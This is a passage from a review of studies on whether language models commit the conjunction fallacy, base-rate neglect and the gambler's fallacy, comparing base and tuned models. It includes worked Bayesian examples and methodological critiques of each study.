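Research on successive OpenAI models seemed to show the opposite. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that intuitive errors became common in earlier GPT models, then declined or disappeared with ChatGPT. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias in reasoning models, presents this result and that of Itzhak and colleagues as complementary, on the grounds that tuning can remove some biases and introduce others.

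The pattern was similar for the conjunction fallacy. According to the literature review in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed it, and GPT-4 committed it less often.

We can't infer the effect of tuning from this trend, because GPT-4 is not a tuned version of GPT-3. It has its own base model, which OpenAI never released, and its training data included mathematics problems chosen to improve its reasoning. Better pretraining, more mathematics and better tuning could each explain the improvement. The improvement also did not extend to every bias. When Itzhak and colleagues gave each model one example of the format, the certainty effect was weaker in GPT-4 than in DaVinci-003 (0.20 versus 0.43), but the decoy effect for more expensive products was stronger (0.38 versus 0.00).

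### A direct test of base-rate use

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the most relevant matched comparison. It tested whether six open base models and their tuned versions could tell if German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. One extra sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study, either 20% or 80%. The task has the same structure as Kahneman and Tversky's engineers and lawyers problem, which combines a description of one case with the proportions of the group it came from. Both versions of each model received the same plain text, without the chat format.

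The measure does not depend on whether the model can recognise AI writing. Laubrock read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), and took the logarithm of their ratio. Bayes' rule for odds says:

odds after reading the text = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence in the text

Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds before reading by 16, from 1/4 to 4. Because the text provides the same evidence in both cases, the final odds should also rise 16-fold for every text, even if the model finds the text uninformative or misreads it. A text that the model rates 50% likely to be AI-written when the share is 20% should get 94% when the share is 80%. In log odds, the correct shift is ln 16, or 2.77.

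| Model | Shift in the base model | As a share of 2.77 | Shift in the finished model | As a share of 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 6% | 10.65 | 384% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 15% | 6.25 | 226% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 18% | 10.93 | 394% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 36% | 5.39 | 194% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 42% | 1.21 | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 51% | 3.67 | 132% |

All six base models shifted their answers too little in response to the base rate, as people do in base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky's participants made roughly 12% of the correct shift, which falls within the base models' range. After post-training, five of the six models shifted too far, the opposite of the human error. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, a model tuned for step-by-step reasoning, which used the base rate about as little as its base model did.

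The size of the shift matters as much as its direction. Qwen3's finished model multiplied the odds by about 39 instead of the correct 16, which exaggerates the base rate's effect but still recognisably uses it. Gemma 3 12B's finished model multiplied them by more than 50,000, which no sensible weighing of the evidence would produce. It may have taken the sentence about the study as a hint about the answer.

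The raw shifts also exaggerate the change, because post-training made the models more extreme in general. The log-odds for texts of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the finished models. The stated share moved the log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 of these standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the finished models. On this measure, the relative weight of the base rate still rose in five families, but by much less.

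Kahneman and Tversky's participants showed base-rate neglect by letting a description outweigh the base rate. But the base models hardly responded to the texts either, so their small shifts may come from a general tendency to stay near even odds rather than from base-rate neglect.

Wording had a large effect too. When Laubrock put the share of human texts first in the sentence, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in the finished Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in the finished OLMo 2. Both shifts remained above 2.77, while those of the base models in the three families given this second test remained below it. But relative to the spread between texts, the base rate gained weight only in Gemma 3 4B.

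Laubrock measured base-rate use only before and after all of post-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 Think both went through instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, but the shift grew fivefold in one and barely changed in the other. A preference stage is evidently not enough to produce the overshoot.

Laubrock also tracked how well the models' answers separated AI texts from human ones across the released intermediate versions. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity score, where zero is chance, fell from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after instruction tuning, then stayed at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 in the final version. If base-rate use changed at the same stages, preference fine-tuning had little to do with it. Testing this guess would require running the base-rate question on the intermediate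 versions.

The test is narrower than the mammogram problem. It covers one kind of judgment and uses only the model's first word, so the model can't work through a calculation. It is good evidence that post-training changes how strongly a stated base rate affects a model's immediate answer, and that this change can replace an error with the opposite error.

### Knowing how common things are

Outside experiments, nobody states the base rate, so the model has to supply it. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. It compared base models with tuned versions, some with instruction tuning alone and others with RLHF as well. In every family, the tuned version matched or beat the base model overall, although it did worse on a few tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

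On several tasks, the score rose from zero after tuning. A base model can score zero because it hasn't learned a figure or because it doesn't answer in a usable form, so this may be another case of tuning revealing what the base model already contained. Either way, the result gives no sign that tuning generally damages knowledge of base rates. These tasks did not test whether the model uses that knowledge in a particular case.

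### Probabilities that should add up

A similar comparison uses the rule that the chances of success and failure must add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked for the two numbers in separate prompts, for 60 everyday situations such as passing an exam. Their score is the sum minus 100, so a model that gives 70% for success and 45% for failure scores +15. They call positive scores optimistic, though a model that overestimates the chance of every outcome, good or bad, also gets a positive score.

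Across eleven base models and their chat versions, whether post-training raised or lowered the score depended on the model family. It lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In the single Gemma pair, the score rose by 53.5 points, from −17.5 to +36.0.

Tuning did not reliably bring the models closer to the rule. The average moved nearer to zero in five of the eleven pairs and further away in six. Qwen3 8B went from +16.1 to +2.1, while Qwen3 4B went from +0.4 to −15.5. An average near zero can also occur when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the base models' figures are less reliable because the Llama 3.1 base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%.

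Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more in post-training and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more. They present this as a hypothesis, and the data cannot confirm it because the base and tuned models in each pair differ by the whole of post-training. If post-training has opposite effects on such a simple rule in two families, a result for one family is weak evidence of how tuning affects the three fallacies in general. The paper also includes a conjunction test, but only on finished models.

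### Predicting what people answer

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, and it measures how human-like the models' responses are. It uses Psych-201, a dataset the researchers assembled from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, questions and answers in order. A model reads the transcript, and at each answer the researchers record the probability it gave to the person's response.

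The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, which here can be called the loss. A lower loss means a better prediction. The Linda problem shows how it behaves. Suppose that 85% of people choose "feminist bank teller", as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment:

| Model's probability for "feminist bank teller" | Average loss | How often the model's top answer matches the person's |
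|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.42 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.69 | No top answer |
| 99% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 1% | 3.92 | 15% |

The third model commits the fallacy almost every time, yet its loss is slightly higher than that of a model that guesses at random. A model can therefore become less human-like on this measure just by assigning more probability to the answer it already rates most likely.

Binz and colleagues found that tuned models had a higher loss than their base models in almost every direct comparison, in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. These effects are small. If the losses followed a bell curve and d were 0.11, a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model would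 exceed one from the base model about 53% of the time.

The gap has grown, however, from 0.02 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations. The chat format does not explain the gap, because the main results come from plain text and the tuned models predicted people even worse in the chat format.

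To test whether tuning did more than make the models more certain, the researchers counted how often each model's top answer matched the person's in the experiments with a fixed set of options. Greater certainty alone would leave the top answer, and therefore this accuracy, unchanged, as in the first and third rows of the table. The tuned models' top answers matched people's less often, so tuning had also changed which answers they favoured.

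Binz and colleagues suggest that the tuned models had moved towards the correct answers on reasoning tasks, where the gap was among the largest. They write that base models might capture human heuristics, which training for correct answers might then overwrite. This is a conjecture. A model predicts people less accurately when it starts to solve problems that people get wrong, but also when it makes new mistakes of its own, and the analysis does not separate the two.

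The pattern across domains doesn't show whether tuned models are correcting human heuristics either. The gap was just as prominent in psycholinguistics, where typical tasks ask whether "bunkpunk" is an English word or how similar two words are. Correcting heuristics can hardly explain the gap there. The reasoning category is also mixed, and includes spotting phishing emails and solving word puzzles. In the list of studies new to Psych-201, no task description mentions the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect or the gambler's fallacy, and the paper reports no results for individual fallacies. A fair test would use only questions that most people get wrong and check whether the tuned model moves towards the right answer or towards a different wrong one.

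Tuning does not always make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments. On tasks it had not seen, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28. The usual decline seems to come from what developers train for rather than from tuning itself.

### How tuned models can be more biased and less human-like

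Tuning appears to make models more like people in Itzhak and colleagues' results and less like people in Binz and colleagues' results, but both results can be true of the same model.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for the certainty effect. If 75% of people choose the $3,000 when it is guaranteed and 35% choose it when it is not, their bias score is 0.40. A base model that gives each option a probability of 50% in both cases has a bias score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. A tuned model that gives the $3,000 a probability of 98% when it is guaranteed and 5% when it is not has a bias score of 0.93 and a loss of 1.04. The tuned model exaggerates the human bias and predicts people's choices less accurately than the base model does.

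Exaggeration can't be the full explanation, because it would make the tuned model's top answers match people's more often than the base model's do. In Psych-201, they matched less often. The format of the experiments probably also matters. Itzhak and colleagues mostly asked single questions with no examples, which puts base models at a disadvantage. A Psych-201 transcript includes many earlier answers by the same person, so a base model can continue the pattern. The Mistral base model's certainty score rose tenfold after a few examples, as we would expect if base models need such context to express human tendencies. The models also differ in age. The gap in human-likeness was close to zero in Qwen2 and became clear only in later generations, and the models in *Instructed to Bias* are older still.

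*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) supports the idea that context matters. It used 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict human decisions in games. (This Shapira is not the one behind the amplification theorems.) The tuned models had typically been through both instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining over money, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-round games, the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71. Even within the bargaining games, tuned models did better in the first round and worse from the second round on.

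Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's explanation is that tuning pulls predictions towards what people ought to do. This makes predictions more accurate in one-round games, where people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, but less accurate in longer games, where they retaliate and return favours. The one-round games provide some direct evidence, as the tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the textbook solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

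The part of the study closest to the three fallacies is a set of 1,001 choices between two gambles with stated probabilities. On these choices, the tuned model predicted people better than its base model in 62 of 90 model pairs. Binz and colleagues, however, found that tuned models predicted people worse in every domain, including risky choice. The studies' different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used the correlation between a model's predictions and the share of people who chose each gamble, which can stay high even when the model is far too certain. The loss in Psych-201 penalises excessive certainty severely.

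## How finished models answer conjunction and base-rate questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so outside researchers can test these assistants only after tuning. Such tests can show how often an assistant commits a fallacy and which wordings bring it out, but not which stage of training is responsible. Some of the studies below include Llama 3, whose base version is public, but they tested only the tuned version.

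Accuracy depends heavily on the question. In 2024 the leading models solved a textbook base-rate problem almost every time, but one of them, GPT-4o, committed the conjunction fallacy on at least 90% of a set of short stories.

### ChatGPT in 2023

For *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) first gave ChatGPT the Linda problem. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and consistently committed the conjunction fallacy. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have been the cause. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI would have had to collect comparisons and retune the model overnight. OpenAI could also have changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, or the answers may just have varied. The episode shows why famous questions make poor tests, since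 a model can start answering the Linda problem correctly without getting any better at conjunctions.

Suri and colleagues therefore wrote a new question. They described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in the corner of a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 fresh chats, as did 10 of 20 people. With so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 68–99% for ChatGPT and 27–73% for people).

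The question is also easy to get wrong. The woman is already reading, so the extra detail, that she likes to read, is almost certainly true. If there is a 20% chance that she is an artist, and 95% of artists who read in cafés like to read, then the chance that she is an artist who likes to read is 19%. Choosing the conjunction breaks the rule, but the two probabilities differ by only one percentage point. Because ChatGPT was prompted to answer without justification, it could not work through the problem first.

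In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors declined or disappeared with ChatGPT. They used a different kind of puzzle, so both results can be right. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* cites another early study, *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2023), in which Chen, Andiappan and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT makes the same biased decisions as people.

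### Problems that supply every number

In August 2024, Li and Rui gave 15 models a set of 16 probability questions. In one of them, someone attacks a victim at night in a city where 15% of people are at least 185 cm tall. A witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that the attacker was tall. Bayes' rule gives:

P(tall, given the witness's report) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

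Someone who ignores the base rate will answer 80%. The five leading models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) gave the right answer 96% of the time, while the six small or older models did so 11% of the time. In earlier studies, fewer than 35% of people solved the problem.

The numbers 15%, 85% and 80% come from the taxicab problem, one of the best-known examples in the psychology of judgment. Li and Rui replaced the taxis with an attacker but kept the numbers, so a model could have produced the answer, 41%, from memory. In another version, the 15% was the share of such attackers who are tall rather than the share of residents. The answer is still 41%, but the leading models' accuracy fell to 75%. People usually find this version easier, so the models' weaknesses are not simply the same as people's.

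One of the low scores comes from a mistake in the answer key. In a variant of the problem, a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, says that the attacker was short. If the witnesses err independently, the probability that the attacker was tall is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.119), or about 23%. Li and Rui accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, which ignore the second witness, so the 39% accuracy reported for the leading models is the share of their answers that fell in this incorrect range.

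### Changing only the base rate

In Li and Rui's professor test, described in an earlier section, the model itself has to estimate how strongly a sketch of the professor, Jason, points to computer science. Whatever the estimate, the model's odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be 9 times as high when the group contains 75 computer scientists in 100 as when it contains 25. The table gives the actual ratios for three sketches: one uninformative, one of a man who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, and one of a man who is imaginative and not very technical.

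| | Uninformative sketch | Computer-science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio for models | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| People (correct ratio 5.4) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

The human figures combine Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with later replications, in which the two groups made up 70% and 30% of the total. On a log scale, people made 41–48% of the correct adjustment, whichever sketch they read. Four of the six models made almost exactly the correct adjustment when the sketch was uninformative. When the sketch fit a stereotype, the models made a smaller share of the correct adjustment than people did in 11 of 12 cases.

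Models may do well on the uninformative sketch partly because they remember a similar one from their training data. Li and Rui's Jason is 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. He is nearly identical to Dick, the uninformative case in Kahneman and Tversky's original study, and many textbooks explain that the right answer for Dick is the base rate.

GPT-4o seems to have answered the computer-science question by judging how much Jason resembled a computer scientist and reporting roughly that number, whatever the base rate. It gave a probability of 78% when the group had 75 computer scientists and 74% when it had 25. With 75, the odds were 3 to 1 before reading the sketch and about 3.5 to 1 after, so GPT-4o treated the sketch as very weak evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.2. With 25, its answer implies that the same sketch multiplied the odds by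 8.5, although the sketch should change the odds by the same factor in both cases.

Changing one word in the prompt fixed this. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the model worked through Bayes' rule step by step. Its answers became 95% and 67%, both of which imply that the sketch multiplies the odds by about 6. The ratio rose from 1.25 to 9.98 for this sketch and from 1.04 to 8.51 for the humanities sketch. Replacing "probability" with "posterior" worked about as well.

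GPT-4o could therefore use a base rate but didn't do so by default. Li and Rui tried the new wording only on this model. A correct ratio doesn't guarantee a correct probability, though, because a model that puts one guess for the strength of the evidence into the formula will get a ratio of 9 however bad the guess is.

In a third experiment, Li and Rui gave GPT-4o a description that contained no numbers. It described Adam, a graduate student who is curious about plants and has a deep love for animals. Asked how likely Adam was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, GPT-4o answered 62%. In response to separate questions, it put the share of graduate students in that field at about 4% and rated the description about as likely for a student in the field (75%) as for one outside it (74%). Those estimates imply that Adam's probability should also be about 4%.

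Li and Rui conclude that the model judged by resemblance and neglected the base rate. The three answers are inconsistent, but the 62% may not be the faulty one. A love of animals is surely more common among future vets than among other students, so 74% looks far too high. Telling GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule did not help much here. It calculated step by step only in response to the last of four increasingly explicit prompts, and it then put the share of students in the field at 10–30%, up from its earlier estimate of 2–4%.

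All the models in these experiments had been through instruction tuning, so the neglect could have come from any stage of training.

### Conjunctions with fitting and irrelevant details

In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether models apply the conjunction rule or react to surface features of a question. They wrote each question in two versions with the same logic, then counted how often a model got one version right and the other wrong. If a model's errors were random, it would get each version wrong about equally often.

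One experiment used 400 questions built from short stories and lists of disease symptoms. In one story, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds nothing in her refrigerator. The question is whether she is more likely to buy food at the grocery store, or to buy food there because she found nothing to eat at home. The alternative version of each question replaced the fitting detail with an irrelevant one, and the shorter option is correct in both versions.

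When asked directly, GPT-4o got 360 of the 400 questions wrong with the fitting detail but right with the irrelevant one, and did the opposite on 5. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's accuracy was with irrelevant details, so a model that applied the rule consistently would score 0.

| Model | Asked directly | Told to think step by step | Shown three solved examples | Three examples and step by step |
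|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 50 | 30 | 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 81 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 70 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56 | 55 | 33 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 95 | 95 | 17 | 19 |

Representativeness predicts this pattern. A model that always picks the more fitting story will choose the conjunction when the detail fits and reject it when the detail is absurd. Its high accuracy on the irrelevant versions would then not come from applying the conjunction rule. Newer models did not do better. GPT-3.5 had a smaller gap than GPT-4o when asked directly, though it may also have made more errors on the irrelevant versions.

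Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet genuine reasoners. Most people would also fail this standard, since Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose details that would fit. The conclusion is also complicated by the fact that three solved examples were enough to bring GPT-4o close to 100% accuracy. The model could apply the rule once it understood the question, so the fault lay in how it answered by default, as with "compute".

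In another experiment, each of 500 questions followed one solved example, either the Linda problem or a similar problem about a man named Bob. Replacing the Linda example with the Bob one lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points in Mistral Large, 47 in Llama 3 70B and 19 in GPT-4 Turbo. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the name "Linda", which presumably appeared often in the models' training data alongside the right answer.

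The Bob example changes more than the name, however. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and the conjunction comes first in his list of options but last in Linda's. A model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would also do worse after the Bob example, if the correct option usually came first in the test questions, as it does in the Michelle question. GPT-4o showed no drop when it answered directly and an 8-point drop when it reasoned step by step. Changing only the name would have been a cleaner test.

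The researchers also replaced celebrities with unknown people, for example by asking about a tour by "Lauren" instead of Taylor Swift. Models tended to do better without the famous name, but the difference was statistically significant in only 19 of 54 comparisons, each based on 100 questions.

### The BRU questions

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions that a psychologist wrote to test eight biases. It includes 40 questions on base rates, 15 on conjunctions and 20 on the gambler's fallacy. The researchers asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction to define the relevant fallacy and look for it. The table shows the number of correct answers.

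| Model and prompt | Base rates (of 40) | Conjunctions (of 15) | Gambler's fallacy (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-4, fallacy named | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, plain | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, fallacy named | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, fallacy named | 14 | 8 | 16 |

The conjunction scores are too imprecise for fine comparisons. GPT-4 scored 11 out of 15 (73%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45–92%. An instruction to look for any cognitive bias raised its score to 14, only two more than an instruction naming the exact fallacy. The poor results on base rates are more reliable, because all three models got at least 33 of the 40 questions wrong. But the leading models scored 96% on the witness problem, so a single "base-rate score" means little unless readers know which questions it covers.

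GPT-4 and Gemini did far better on gambler's fallacy questions than on base-rate questions, so the same model can be much more prone to one of the three errors than to another.

Naming the fallacy helped in every row, which suggests that the models had learned about these errors but did not recognize when they were relevant. In a separate check, GPT-4o identified the intended bias in 65% of the 205 questions, or 80% if synonyms and broader categories count. But naming the fallacy reveals part of the answer, and someone who wants advice about a medical test is unlikely to ask first for a definition of base-rate neglect.

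The paper's best result, 93.5% accuracy for GPT-4, comes from a version of the test in which models could also respond that they were not sure. This figure covers only the 60% of questions that GPT-4 answered. On conjunctions, GPT-4 scored 100% by answering 7 questions correctly and declining the other 8.

### Beliefs, tastes and model size

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for trends across model generations and sizes. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and include one on base-rate neglect and one on the gambler's fallacy. The other six concern what economists call preferences, meaning tastes for risk, delay and so on. These "preference-based" questions are unrelated to preference fine-tuning.

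On the ten questions about beliefs, larger and newer models were more often right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. But on the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models more often made the choices that most people make and that violate standard decision theory. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, and the older Claude 2 to one.

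Some of Claude 3 Opus's answers to the base-rate question were wrong but not human-like, so not all of its errors there are cases of the human fallacy.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that the newer models developed more human-like preferences partly because developers relied more on RLHF, and more accurate beliefs partly because of larger training datasets and more computing power. Their experiment can't test either idea, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways and the researchers had no measure of how much RLHF each model received.

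A simpler explanation for both trends is that the models remember textbook discussions of these questions, which the researchers took word for word from published experiments. Textbooks usually give the right answer to problems about beliefs and warn against the common mistake. For choices between gambles, they report what most people choose, and neither option is a mistake on its own. A model that remembered more of this material would therefore give more correct answers to the belief problems and more human-like answers to the gambles. New questions with the same structure would help to test this.

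The researchers also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational, but adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

### GPT-5 on election forecasts

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* tests GPT-5, a newer model released in August 2025, on a task without stereotypes or well-known answers. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, psychologists had asked people for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, and each time it answered as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants.

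A judgment counted as a conjunction fallacy if it gave two results together a higher probability than at least one of them alone. GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8% of its judgments and people in 58.5% of theirs. The most blatant errors, in which the conjunction was rated more probable than both of its parts, made up about 22% of people's judgments and 0.1% of GPT-5's.

Rating a conjunction even one percentage point above one of its parts counts as a fallacy, and questions about election results make such small violations likely. States tend to swing together. If a candidate is sure to win Missouri whenever he wins Ohio, the probability of winning both equals the probability of winning Ohio, so a tiny inconsistency between the two estimates is enough to produce a fallacy. Costello and Watts's account of human errors, in which noise reverses the order of two similar estimates, would apply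 here to both people and GPT-5.

GPT-5 also rated "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone in 18.7% of cases. Runs with more conjunction errors also had more of these disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, whereas people showed almost no correlation between the two. The researchers see a resemblance to a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but note that the low error rates could also explain the correlation.

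Ordinary arithmetic could also produce this result. Suppose GPT-5 gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, but gives "A and B" 45%, which is 5 points more than B. If it obeys the addition rule, it will give "A or B" 60 + 40 − 45 = 55%, which is 5 points less than A. Each conjunction error then creates an equal error for "or".

The setup may have made GPT-5's answers more consistent on some questions and less consistent on others. GPT-5 had access to only its seven most recent answers, which the researchers intended as a rough equivalent of human memory. The survey began with the six single events, so when GPT-5 estimated Donald Trump's chance in a state, it still had access to any answer it had given for Biden and could subtract that from 100. The two numbers added up to 100% almost every time, while people missed by an average of 25 points. But by the time GPT-5 reached many of the conjunctions,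 it could no longer check them against its answers about single states. The researchers did not vary the length of this memory.

The researchers checked whether knowing the election result had helped GPT-5. When they asked 100 of the simulated participants about unnamed candidates in 2028 instead, the share of conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9%, so hindsight evidently doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage over people.

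The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-5's probabilities were more consistent than those of people doing the same task. It didn't test base-rate neglect or use a Linda-like description, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would be misled, as GPT-4o was, by details that fit a description. It also didn't compare GPT-5 with an earlier model, so the size of any improvement over GPT-4o is unknown.

### Reasoning, checkable training or memory

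GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The researchers told it to give intuitive first impressions but left its reasoning effort at the default, medium. It could therefore deliberate where people may not have, which could account for some of its lead. Running the same survey at several levels of reasoning effort would measure how much.

The evidence from older models is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. Calculation clearly helped GPT-4o on the Jason problem. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a general instruction to think step by step reduced GPT-4o's gap from 89 to 70 points, but left Mistral Large's unchanged and increased GPT-3.5's from 39 to 50. When the instruction followed three solved examples, it made GPT-4o worse. A model can use the extra steps to explain why a detail fits the story, which makes the wrong answer look better. Extra reasoning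 seems to help most when it leads the model to a formula.

These results come from prompting, so they may not apply to models trained to reason. Laubrock's result for the reasoning model OLMo 3 Think doesn't settle whether they do, because the model had no chance to reason before it answered.

If reasoning models turn out to make fewer errors of probability, RLVR is an obvious possible cause, but so is memorisation of textbook problems. Success on the classic questions can't distinguish the two, since either could produce it. The timing suggests that RLVR was not necessary for that success, because the leading models of mid-2024 already solved the witness problem before RLVR became widespread. Memory of particular answers can't be the full explanation either. When GPT-4o computed Jason's probabilities, it had to choose its own figure for the strength of the sketch, so no textbook could have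 supplied the results.

A small change to the witness problem would show whether a finished model calculates the answer or recalls it. If 5% of people are tall instead of 15%, and the witness is still right 80% of the time, the correct answer is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A model that recalls the textbook answer will give 41%, and one that neglects the base rate will give 80%. An answer of 17% would show that the model had calculated it, but not which stage of training had made it able to.

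## Coin flips and random choices before and after tuning

GPT-4 answered most of Zhong and colleagues' gambler's fallacy questions correctly, but it switches between heads and tails far too often when it writes out coin flips itself.

Researchers describe a series of flips by its alternation rate, which is the share of flips that differ from the one before, and by its runs, which are streaks of the same outcome. Twenty flips contain 19 neighbouring pairs. In a fair series, half of these pairs differ on average, which gives 9.5 changes. At an alternation rate of 0.6, each flip has a 60% chance of differing from the one before, and the average rises to 11.4 changes. This small increase makes long runs much rarer. About 46% of fair 20-flip series contain a run of five or more, compared with about 24% at a rate of 0.6.

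A model's random choices can go wrong in three ways:

- It may expect reversals (the gambler's fallacy). This pushes the alternation rate above 0.5.
- It may have a favourite answer, whatever came before. This pushes the alternation rate down. A model that picks heads 80% of the time, independently on each flip, has a rate of only 0.32 (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).
- It may state the correct probabilities and then fail to follow them.

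### Coin flips from tuned models

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 series of 50 flips at each of 13 probabilities. The model text-davinci-003, which Itzhak and colleagues also tested, alternated between heads and tails more often than chance would, so its runs were too short. GPT-4 did the same, but less strongly. ChatGPT showed no clear pattern, and when the coin was supposed to favour tails, most of its series ended up repeating tails.

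A simple formula reproduced part of text-davinci-003's behaviour:

probability of tails next = 2 × stated probability of tails − share of tails in the last five flips

If four of the last five flips of a fair coin were tails, the formula puts the probability of tails on the next flip at 20% (2 × 0.5 − 0.8), which is the gambler's fallacy. For a coin with 50% tails, though, the models mostly repeated "heads, tails, heads, tails". People alternate far less strictly, so this may be a stock pattern rather than an expectation about chance.

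All of these OpenAI models were tuned. Text-davinci-002, which had instruction tuning but not RLHF, could not follow the stated probability at all, so the pattern could be measured only in the version with RLHF. This does not show that RLHF created the pattern. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that tuning may have given the models access to human-made "random" series in their pretraining text, or may have made them avoid repetition in general.

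The untuned models in the study were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Tulu 2, which is Llama 2 after instruction tuning, with and without DPO. Comparing the two versions could have isolated the effect of preference fine-tuning on the gambler's fallacy, but they report no alternation rates or runs for either. They do report a difference on another task, judging whether a series came from a random process. As a repeating pattern grew longer, the largest DPO model switched sharply from "random" to "non-random", while open models without DPO hardly changed their answers.

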